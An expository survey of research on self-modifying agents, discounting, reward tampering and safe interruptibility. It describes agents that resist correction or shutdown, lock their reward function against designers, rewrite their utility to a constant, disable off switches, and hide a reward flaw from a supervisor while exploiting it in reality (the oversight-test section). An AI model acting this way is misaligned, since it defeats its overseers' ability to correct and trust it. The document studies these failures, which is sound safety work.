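The proof is by induction. The initial policy acts optimally by assumption. Now suppose that the policy running at step t acts optimally, but installs a successor that would act suboptimally after one particular observation. The successor would do worse than the initial policy after that observation and no better after any other. Because the agent assigns every observation a positive probability, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than the initial policy's. Installing it would therefore be suboptimal, which contradicts the assumption that the policy at step t acts optimally. The installed successor must therefore act optimally at step t + 1, and the same reasoning applies to each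 later step.

Ties no longer matter, because the agent may rewrite itself any number of times as long as each new version does equally well. For instance, it can install a faster program that makes the same choices, which a penalty on all self-modification would discourage.

A policy's choices include the names of other policies, so there are always more policies than names, and the best policy might not have a name. A theorem of Lattimore and Hutter guarantees that a best policy exists for an agent that can't modify itself, and Everitt and colleagues show that they can always add a name for that policy. They rely on the fact that a self-modifying policy has exactly the same value as an ordinary policy that takes the same actions in the world.

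### Limits of the theorem

The guarantee covers only histories that can occur under the agent's policy. A chess program that will never open with a particular pawn move loses nothing by installing a successor that plays terribly after that move. This is harmless unless a fault makes the program play that move anyway.

The theorem also assumes modification-independence, meaning that a rewrite matters only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro's lecture lists three unusual cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function, and each violates this assumption. In the first, the utility function refers to itself, for example by scoring the total time the stored function has the value zero, so a rewrite directly changes the agent's utility. In the second, the function takes up so much storage that the agent would like to free memory by deleting parts it never expects to use.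 In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, the agent deters attackers by adopting a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and letting them see that desire.

The assumption also fails if the environment can read the agent's program, as in Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011). Such an environment can reward the agent for changing its own program.

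Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions will change its program, and they name this as the next assumption to relax. They deliberately exaggerate its powers by letting it make any modification at any time. If an agent with unlimited access leaves its goals alone, so will an agent with less access. But if an inconsistent discounter with unlimited access would change its goals, it doesn't follow that one with less access would, because it may have good reason to make an edit but no means of making it.

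A stable goal can be a problem for the designers, since a realistic agent will also resist their attempts to correct a mistake in it.

### When a rewrite pays

Time-inconsistent discounting can give an agent a reason to modify itself even when modification-independence holds. The theorem requires the initial policy to be optimal by the agent's first weights. An agent that replans at every step with sliding weights does have a policy, because it has a rule for what to do after every history. But that policy takes the 16 on Tuesday, although waiting is better by Monday's weights, so the agent fails the theorem's condition even before the first rewrite.

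The induction works for a discount curve of any shape, as long as all the weights are positive and have a finite sum, because it always uses the first self's score. If Monday's self installed the policy that is best by Monday's weights, every later version of the agent would keep to that policy. A constant rate matters because it makes planning afresh at each step equivalent to keeping the original plan.

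Together with Lattimore and Hutter's characterization of consistent discounting, this leads to a result that Everitt and colleagues don't state. Consider a realistic agent that plans afresh at each step unless it rewrites itself, can make any rewrite without giving anything up, and correctly predicts what it will do with and without the rewrite. Suppose also that modification-independence holds and that each self gives every later date a positive weight, with its weights having a finite sum. Then some self strictly gains from a rewrite in at least one environment if and only if the agent's discounting is time-inconsistent.

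If the discounting is consistent, the agent's selves at different times all have the same optimal policies. Replanning at each step therefore achieves as much value as any policy could, measured by the present self's discount weights. Self-modification can achieve only what some ordinary policy could, so the agent gains nothing from it in any environment.

If the discounting is inconsistent, some pair of selves will disagree about a single choice between a reward of r on one date and a reward of 1 on a later date, where r lies between the two selves' ratios. If the later self makes that choice, the earlier self strictly gains from a rewrite that forces the other option. Foreseeing the choice doesn't by itself help the earlier self, because it has no other decision to make in this environment.

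How much self 1 gains from a rewrite depends on how far apart the ratios are. Suppose self 2 must choose between a reward of r on date 2 and a reward of 1 on date 3. The table gives the weight of date 3 as a fraction of the weight of date 2, first for self 1 and then for self 2. The last column gives the limit of what self 1 could gain from a rewrite as r approaches the value least favourable to self 1.

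| Discounting | Ratio for self 1 | Ratio for self 2 | Limit of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, fixed to dates | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Present-biased, β = 1/2 and δ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-step look-ahead | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The construction works for the agent with the two-step look-ahead, even though that agent gives some dates no weight. The result still requires positive weights because the construction fails for an agent that counts only the present step. That agent is inconsistent under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because its later selves care about rewards to which its first self is indifferent. But no self would give up anything to control another, so none gains from a rewrite.

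An agent that discounts consistently gains nothing from rewriting its goals in any environment, while one that discounts inconsistently gains in at least one environment, which it may never encounter. If the agent is inconsistent only because of rounding errors, the gain is so small that even the slightest drawback of rewriting them could outweigh it.

A hyperbolic discounter that ties its discount weights to calendar dates meets the theorem's condition from then on, so it has the same reason to protect its goals as a geometric discounter.

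A designer might try to prevent that one change by making the agent averse to editing itself. Omohundro doubts that this would work, because an agent with a strong aversion to changing its own code could still build another agent to do the computations it wants, or run a new program on top of the old one and edit that instead. A consistent discounter has no reason to use these workarounds to change its discounting, but an inconsistent one might.

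### Whether an AI would risk changing itself

All these results assume the agent knows what a rewrite will do. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that real AI systems will be much less certain, and that most systems able to improve themselves will have good reason not to.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the new system the same objective may not prevent this, because if the objective counts only the paper clips a system makes itself, the new system is a stronger competitor to the first.

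Even two AIs trained on the same objective could end up with different goals, because training can instil a goal that differs from the one the trainer specified. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It learned to collect keys and went on collecting them in a new setting where it had twice as many as it could use. The paper clip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal, while its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips but would fail by the first AI's goals.

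This is Omohundro's goal-preservation argument applied to gains in ability. Omohundro expects an AI to improve itself while protecting its goals, but Salib expects it to forgo the improvement if it can't do both. Salib thinks an AI will probably recognize the danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can control what its successor wants. AIs of roughly human ability would then prefer not to improve themselves further, and progress would level off for a time if the decision were theirs. He acknowledges that people might keep improving AIs without the AIs' agreement.

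The argument is convincing for improvement by further training, if the AI can't predict how training will change its goals. It is weaker for edits whose effects are well understood, such as switching to a faster program that provably makes the same choices. Salib accepts that better hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he suspects that running at a very different speed could lead to new priorities. In a forum version of the paper, he adds that a successor whose goals had changed would not want to change back, so the first AI couldn't count on undoing a mistake.

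One of Salib's points applies to discounting, though he doesn't discuss it. Two exact copies of an AI will compete if each wants to maximize the amount of metal that it bends itself, because "itself" refers to a different machine in each copy. He thinks such goals are likely to be common, since training usually rewards a system for what it does. The "now" in a sliding discount rule similarly refers to a different time each day, so the goals of an agent's Monday and Tuesday selves can conflict even though both run identical programs.

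An inconsistent discounter therefore has to weigh a foreseeable change in its preferences against the risk that editing itself will cause a worse, unforeseen one. Suppose that in the choice between 16 and 30, the agent has probability p of botching the edit, which would leave Monday's self with nothing. Attempting the edit is then worth 10(1 − p) and leaving the program alone is worth 8, so the agent should go ahead if p is below 20%. If the Tuesday payment were 19, leaving the program alone would be worth 9.5, and the agent should go ahead only if p is below 5%. A geometric discounter should accept no risk, because it has nothing to gain from the edit.

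The risk of the edit depends on how the agent represents its discounting. If the discount weights come from an explicit formula, the agent only has to add one term. If its impatience is a learned disposition spread over billions of parameters, the agent would first have to find and understand it, and Salib's doubts apply in full. An external lock might then be a safer way to hold its later self to the plan.

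## Agents that misjudge what a rewrite will do

A geometric discounter agrees with its later selves about timing, but its goal can still change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that goal preservation also requires the agent to judge possible futures by its current utility function and to predict how a rewrite will affect its later policy. An agent that discounts at a constant rate can fail either condition, and Everitt and colleagues prove what can happen when it does.

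### Forecasts that leave out the rewrite

Everitt and colleagues call an agent ignorant if it predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever policy it installs. Like a realistic agent, it judges that future by its present utility function, u. When it considers an action together with a next policy, it scores the pair as

Q = expected value of [u + γ · V(present policy)].

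A realistic agent would use V(next policy) instead. The ignorant agent's score doesn't depend on what it installs.

The proof compares two policies that differ only in which successor they install after one particular history. The ignorant agent expects the same policy to keep running in both cases. Under modification-independence, its beliefs and utilities also don't depend on past rewrites. The two predicted futures therefore match step by step, and the agent gives them the same value. It is indifferent between keeping its program, improving it and wrecking it, so an optimal policy may do any of these.

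Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns 1 at every step, and one possible rewrite would leave it earning nothing from the next step on. A realistic agent values keeping its program at 10 and the rewrite at 1, while an ignorant agent values both at 10.

In this model, a rewrite is separate from the agent's action in the world, but a single physical action can also change the agent. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Say a careful route earns 0.9 at this step and a rocky one earns 1 but ruins the computer. The ignorant rover values the careful route at 9.9 and the rocky one at 10, so it drives over the rocks. It will accept any amount of damage to itself for a small immediate gain.

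Consistent discounting doesn't help an agent that expects the same future whether or not it rewrites itself, because identical futures have the same value under any discount weights. For the same reason, a hyperbolic discounter that is ignorant in this way has no motive to rewrite itself.

AIXI is also ignorant in this sense. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain that AIXI believes it interacts with its environment from outside, so it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect to be part of the game. With geometric discounting, AIXI therefore has no reason to change or protect its program.

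Some variants of AIXI drop this assumption. Self-AIXI, for example, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. But a better model of the world isn't always enough, since an agent could understand self-modification and still maximize the ignorant score.

Some common learning algorithms have the same defect. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests Q-learning in a small grid where the agent can reach a gold coin worth 50. On the way, it can drink from a flask of whisky that impairs its later moves. Q-learning evaluates drinking as if the agent will then walk straight to the gold, so it doesn't learn to avoid the flask.

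The designers of the test thought this happened because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns about the best policy rather than the one the agent is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation is wrong. They study agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out. One version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, ignores such changes just as Q-learning does, because it evaluates the next step using the action its policy would choose. Another version uses the action carried out, so its estimates reflect the changes. Designers may want an agent to ignore later changes to its program, but such an agent will not avoid damaging itself either.

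### Ignorance and naivety

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the naive discounter, which wrongly expects its present values to persist. An ignorant agent makes a similar mistake when it expects its present policy to persist.

The difference matters when the agent can edit its program. The hyperbolic discounter must choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it can leave its program alone, install a helpful rewrite that waits for the 30, or install a harmful one that gets nothing. By Monday's weights, these options are actually worth 8, 10 and 0. The table shows what different agents expect from each option.

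| Agent on Monday | No rewrite | Helpful rewrite | Harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated and realistic | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Naive and realistic | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sophisticated and ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Naive and ignorant | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the first agent would give anything up for the helpful rewrite. Inconsistent discounting gives an agent a motive to rewrite its program only if the agent can correctly predict both what it will do with its current program and what it will do with the rewritten one.

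The naive and realistic agent sees no benefit in the helpful rewrite, but it rejects the harmful one. The ignorant agents are indifferent to both. Switching to geometric discounting would make the naive agent's forecast correct, because its later self would follow the plan, but it would leave the ignorant agents just as exposed to harmful rewrites.

The sophisticated and ignorant agent might still bind itself by other means. Miller and Yampolskiy describe someone who wants to play video games today and clean a room tomorrow, but who expects to want to put the cleaning off again. They could promise a roommate $1,000 if the room isn't clean. A sophisticated and ignorant agent could understand why that promise would help, because it changes the consequences of its later choices, but would see no point in editing its own program to get the same result.

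### Judging the future by the future goal

An agent can also predict a rewrite correctly and judge the result by the wrong standard. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point:

Q = expected value of [next utility function + γ · V].

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that an agent that judges future outcomes by whatever utility function it will have at that time can do no better than to install one that returns 1 in every situation. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the agent then gets the highest possible score, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, whatever it does in the world.

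One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1 by typing a command. If it expects to earn 0.5 per step by playing well and γ = 0.9, it values playing on at 5 and the edit at 10, so it makes the edit.

A realistic agent would foresee that after the edit it would have no reason to prefer winning moves. If its careless play earned 0.1 per step, the edit would be worth only 1 by its present utility function, so it would go on playing chess. It might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, called wireheading, because the agent corrupts its evidence without changing its goal.

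After the edit, the hedonistic agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its high scores and stopping anyone from restoring its old utility function. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous outcome because the agent could be hard to stop. In milder cases, the agent would not care whether anyone shut it down.

The hedonistic motive doesn't depend on discounting. The edit gives every step the highest possible utility, so it gives the highest total under geometric, hyperbolic or any other weights. The edit works against the agent's present goal, whereas a hyperbolic discounter that fixes its weights to dates does so because its present ranking of outcomes favors the change.

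The two motives need different remedies. Discount weights that stay consistent over time remove the hyperbolic discounter's motive but do not weaken the chess agent's motive to edit its goal. Judging the future by present utility stops the chess agent from editing its goal, but it also gives the Monday self a reason to restrain the Tuesday self.

An agent could also make the hedonistic mistake with its discount weights. If it scored the future by the weights it was about to install, it would make every weight as large as possible instead of fixing its current hyperbolic weights to calendar dates. This is because a payoff of 30 on Wednesday is worth 10 at a weight of 1/3 and 30 at a weight of 1.

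### A small error that grows

An agent that uses the realistic score may still fail to maximize it exactly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent with a constant discount factor whose initial policy is within ε of the best possible value. At each later step t, they compare the policy the agent has by then with its original policy, restored at that point. They value the difference from step t onwards, without discounting it back to the start. The average loss can be as large as

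min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most that any agent can earn from step t onwards. The bound follows because the first self discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) · δ. The first self's total loss is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows as follows:

| Step | Largest average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
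| 67 | 10, everything the agent could earn |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Each of its programs installs the next in a series, and with these numbers the first 66 earn 1 each and all later ones earn 0. Discounted to the start, the lost rewards are worth 10 · 0.9^66, or about 0.0096, so the first program is within 0.01 of the best possible value even though it leads to permanent failure.

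Better optimization delays the failure only slightly. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the agent a hundred times more accurate, but the limit still reaches 10 at step 111.

When an agent discounts geometrically, each later self rescales the weights on future rewards, which keeps the ranking of policies the same but changes the size of an error. A loss that the first self values at 0.0096 is worth 10 to the self that suffers it. Consistent discounting therefore protects the goals of an agent that always picks the best option, but not those of an agent that accepts any option close enough to the best.

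Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about the distant future, they have lost at most ε. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting for practical reasons, such as making the calculations manageable, while still caring about the agent's long-term performance. In that case, the failure at step 67 is as bad as a failure at step 1.

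In slides from a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues identify exponential discounting as the cause and call for work on alternatives. Their argument extends to any date-based weights, and it gives much better results when the weights fall slowly. Suppose an agent permanently gives step t the weight 1/t^1.1, a slightly steepened hyperbola fixed to the calendar. The first self's weights add up to about 10.6, close to the geometric agent's 10. But the total weight of all later steps stays above 0.01 until about step 10^30, so an agent within 0.01 of the best value can't fail permanently before then. For an agent with a finite lifetime and no discounting, the average loss from any step onwards never exceeds ε.

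The limit applies to the average over everything the agent might observe, so things can go wrong much sooner in one unlucky history. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the first observation is a particular signal. The agent could install a successor that earns nothing from step 2 onwards if the signal appears. This lowers the first self's expected value by 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which is within its tolerance of 0.01.

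### What the bound assumes

Tětek and colleagues analyze the worst case and do not claim that every such agent will perform this badly. Their agent can make any rewrite at any step, runs forever and has no human operators to correct it. They place only an upper limit on its error, which allows the entire error to be a rewrite that ruins the distant future. An agent that made random mistakes might do far less damage.

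The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves also depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that such an agent stays within ε of the best value after every history, so it can't deteriorate. The self-modifying agent has to meet that standard only at the start. If a fixed program also had to meet it only at the start, it could fail in the same way, by acting well for 66 steps and badly afterwards. Self-modification is dangerous here because it can remove whatever kept the original program accurate at later steps.

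Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that knew its own limits would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. This knowledge might not help in their model, because the agent could also make errors when reasoning about its own errors.

### Errors that stay the same size

Other imperfections can harm an agent more at first, but self-modification doesn't make them worse. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that always choose the option they judge best but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. The table gives their worst-case bounds for an agent with γ = 0.9.

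| Imperfection | Bound at step 1 | Bound at step 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy is 0.01 below the best value | 0.01 | 10 |
| Utility of each situation is off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities are off by up to 0.01 at each step | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Discount factor should be 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The last row measures the loss using the correct factor of 0.95, under which the agent could earn up to 20. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps with nothing afterwards, and nothing for seven steps with a reward of 1 at every step after that. With a factor of 0.9, it values these at 5.2 and 4.8 and takes the early rewards. With the correct factor, they are worth 6.0 and 14.0, so it loses about 7.9 by being too impatient. The worst case is a choice like this one in which the early rewards end, and the late ones begin, at the point that makes the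 agent indifferent between them.

The agent makes a serious mistake, but rewriting itself doesn't make the mistake worse. All its selves discount by a factor of 0.9, so they agree, and it installs only successors that do equally well by that factor. Tětek and colleagues prove the same bound for impatient agents whether or not they can modify themselves. An agent with the wrong discount rate can therefore have stable goals, provided the rate is constant and the agent optimizes perfectly.

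### Later work on imperfect self-modifiers

Later research has found other ways that a series of apparent improvements can leave an agent worse off. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automated check that always finishes can accept every rewrite that is a real improvement and reject all others. For any such check, one can write a candidate program that runs the check on its own code, then fails if the check accepts it and works if the check rejects it. A Gödel machine avoids bad rewrites by accepting only those it can prove are improvements, but it must then miss infinitely many good ones.

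An agent can check a rewrite reliably if it only has to measure performance within a time limit, but performance outside that limit can then get worse. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, an agent starts out able to solve ten tasks, but too slowly to score. Each rewrite makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The agent of Tětek and colleagues fails similarly because its losses occur so far in the future that they hardly affect its score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would expose the lost abilities.

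A rewrite can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever that improves its score on its existing data. Each change seems to help, but without a limit on complexity the learner may end up with so many possible curves that it can't determine from its data which are right. The paper proves that the learner keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if the complexity of everything it could rewrite itself into has a fixed limit.

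Language-model agents also rewrite themselves imperfectly in experiments, although these experiments don't test the predicted exponential decline. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 100 trials in which an agent edited its own code to improve its results on a mathematics benchmark. Performance fell temporarily in 92% of trials, and in 14% the agent finished worse than it began. It usually recovered because it could change direction or return to an earlier version, but the agent in the worst-case construction never does either.

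*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tests agents that start with different written statements of values. When the agents could edit these statements every round, the spread in their performance shrank about threefold, and the best and worst groups moved towards the middle. This suggests the original values lost much of their influence, but doesn't show why the agents edited the statements.

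*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the results of Everitt and colleagues and of Tětek and colleagues. It describes as an open question whether systems based on language models can preserve their authorized goals when they repeatedly revise the process that produces their successors.

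## An agent whose reward function can be changed by others

A geometric discounter that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to change that goal, but the goal might still change. Designers correct mistakes in reward functions, manufacturers send out updates, and accidents corrupt stored numbers. The agent's later self will then pursue a different goal and abandon the earlier plan, even though the agent discounts consistently.

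Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this second source of time inconsistency in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents act for a fixed number of steps, m, and add up rewards without discounting. The reward at each step up to m therefore always has a weight of 1, and an agent's present and future selves can disagree only because their reward functions differ.

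### How a remedy for tampering creates disagreement

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which captures the task the designers have in mind, from the implemented one, which is typically a program on a nearby computer. Let Θₜ be the implemented function at step t, and let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward it gives for the state of the world at that step, Sₜ. At step k, a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximizes the expected value of

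R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

The agent can increase this sum by doing the task or by changing the later reward functions. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine suggested a remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization. At step k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores every state in them with the function it has now:

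R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Raising the rewards that a later function will give does not increase this sum. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows the parameters of its reward function. An agent that instead learns to predict its rewards from experience lacks this protection, though it may look similar, because once it has received some tampered rewards, an accurate model will predict high rewards for tampering.

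As a side effect, the remedy makes the sum depend on k, so if the reward function changes between steps 3 and 4, the agent's selves at those steps have different objectives. The agent might push rocks into a goal area for several steps and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Unlike a hyperbolic discounter's selves, which apply different weights to the same rewards, this agent's selves differ only in their reward functions.

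### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to plan when its reward function may change. An inconsistency-considering agent, which is sophisticated in the sense used for discounting, works backwards from the last step. It calculates what each later self would do with each reward function it might have by then, and judges the results by its present reward function. An inconsistency-ignoring agent, which is naive by design, plans as if its present self will make every later choice. It takes the first action of that plan, then plans again with whatever reward function it has at the next step.

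They compare these agents with the standard one in a small grid containing rocks, a diamond and a goal area. At each step, the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers intend a reward of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. A user stands on the direct route to the objects and sets both rewards to their intended values if the agent passes. The grid also has a tile for each reward, and stepping on a tile switches its reward between −1 and +1.

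Suppose, to simplify, that an agent starts with a reward of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds and has three routes. If it goes past the user, it can keep an object in the goal area for 7 steps. If it goes around the user, it can do so for 5 steps. If it also makes a detour over the diamond tile, it has 4 steps left and time to bring both a rock and a diamond. The table shows how each agent values these routes.

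| Route | Standard | Inconsistency-considering | Inconsistency-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| Around the user | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Around the user and over the diamond tile | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The standard agent steps on the tile, because rocks and diamonds will then both earn rewards. The inconsistency-considering agent foresees that if it passes the user, its later self will bring a diamond, which its current reward function scores at −1 per step, so it goes around the user and gathers rocks. The inconsistency-ignoring agent expects to bring a rock whatever happens, so it takes the shortest route. The user corrects its reward function on the way, and it brings a diamond instead.

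Optimal agents in Everitt and colleagues' grid behave in the same three ways, and only the inconsistency-ignoring agent does what the designers intended. By its first self's standards, that agent makes a bad mistake, since it expects a reward of 7 and gets −7. The inconsistency-considering agent avoids this mistake and would sacrifice up to 2 units of reward to lock its reward function so that it could walk safely past the user.

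The good result also depends on where the user stands. An inconsistency-ignoring agent has no reason to seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues add that it would walk over the parameter tiles if they were on its shortest route, even though this would reverse its goal.

### Tracing the motive through a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to show that these motives don't depend on one grid. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it is maximizing, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards.

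In the standard agent's diagram, a path runs from the first action to the second reward function and then directly to the second reward, which gives the agent a motive to tamper with that function. Current-reward optimization removes the link from the second reward function to the second reward, because the agent's first self evaluates every state with the first reward function.

A longer causal chain remains for the inconsistency-considering agent. Its first action can affect the second reward function, which affects the second action and, through it, the third state. The agent scores that state with its first reward function, so it can benefit by controlling what its successor wants, which is Omohundro's reason for goal preservation.

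The inconsistency-ignoring agent's diagram has no such path, because the first self plans as if it will choose the second action itself, using the first reward function. The diagram shows the problem the agent solves. In reality, the second reward function determines the second action, but the designers have built an agent that plans as if it didn't.

An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists. The inconsistency-considering agent needs only a later reward function whose best policies are also best under its present one, so it doesn't need to preserve the program itself. A change that doubled every reward would be harmless, just as doubling every discount weight is.

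### Three assumptions about the reward function

These conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state these absences as three assumptions, which together make up the modification-independence condition in the 2016 theorem on realistic agents.

The initial assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function. The agent might then adopt a more cooperative one to persuade them to cooperate with it.

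The function must also be uninformative, meaning that knowing it doesn't help anyone predict what will happen in the world. Otherwise, an inconsistency-considering agent might alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, since the reaction could reveal something useful. An inconsistency-ignoring agent doesn't have this motive if it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

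Finally, the function must be state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world at each step regardless of which reward function the agent has by then. If a cautious designer added a penalty for every step on which the stored function differed from the original, a correction would be a loss in itself under the present function. A large enough penalty would make even an inconsistency-ignoring agent walk around the user.

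Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully meet these conditions and recommend judging each case separately.

### Protection from accidents or openness to correction

The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about their own mistakes. An inconsistency-considering agent protects its reward function from faults and attackers, but also from changes by its designers. An inconsistency-ignoring agent lets its designers change the reward function, but doesn't protect it from faults or attackers.

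Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, but Everitt and colleagues want it to do more, such as keep the means of correction in working order. The inconsistency-ignoring agent has no reason to repair a broken update channel. It also has no reason to avoid actions that its later self will regret. If its present reward function rewards diamonds, it will start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if the user is about to tell it that they no longer want diamonds.

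A designer can add specific protections, such as a penalty for stepping on the parameter tiles. Whether anyone can write a complete list of penalties for a complicated environment is an open question.

Another approach is to give the agent one permanent objective, to satisfy the intended reward function, and have it treat what the user tells it as evidence about what that function is. Its selves then don't disagree, because later ones know more but still have the same objective. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to a user it trusts as soon as possible.

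The agent never observes the intended rewards, so the designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to them. If they get this wrong, the agent will learn the wrong goal. The agent may also seek information about its goal in objectionable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference

Designers may choose between these behaviours without realizing it when they choose a learning algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the related case in which a supervisor sometimes overrides an agent's actions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. This reduces the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns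 to stay indoors, although the designers still consider carrying boxes more important.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. An agent can fail this test. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent has two policies. The first earns 1 per step but passes through a place where a supervisor may force a move that earns 0. The second earns 0.9 per step and avoids that place. Without interruptions, the policies are worth 2 and 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half of the time, the first is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the second and is never interrupted.

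Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by updating its estimates with the next action its own policy would choose, instead of the one the supervisor imposed. Interruptions must leave the agent enough freedom to explore, so their probability can only approach 1 gradually.

They also considered universal agents. AIXI is a poor candidate for proving safe interruptibility because it may explore too little to learn to act well. But they proved that another uncomputable agent is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. This agent acts on the first hypothesis in its list that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. The gap between its performance and that of the best policy shrinks to zero only on average over time, but the result still shows that an agent can be very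 capable without learning to resist interruption. The proof uses a constant discount factor.

Langlois and Everitt extended the comparison to other kinds of interference and added evolution strategies, which vary a whole policy and keep the changes that increase reward. They tested the agents on the off-switch grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables the switch. They also used the grid with whisky that impairs later moves, and an oversight test of their own.

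In the oversight test, the agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Oversight test |
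|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality and gets caught: −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action its policy would choose | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning: −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Yes | No | Exploits the flaw in simulation: 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality: 3 |

Every algorithm that leaves the off switch alone also drinks the whisky, which shows the same trade-off between accepting correction and avoiding accidents. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores in the oversight test may be the most desirable because they expose the flaw to the supervisor, whereas the evolved policy gets the highest score by hiding it.

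Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grids by deciding what counts as interference. A Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky if it records the move it chose and treats the stumble that the whisky causes as part of the environment's response.

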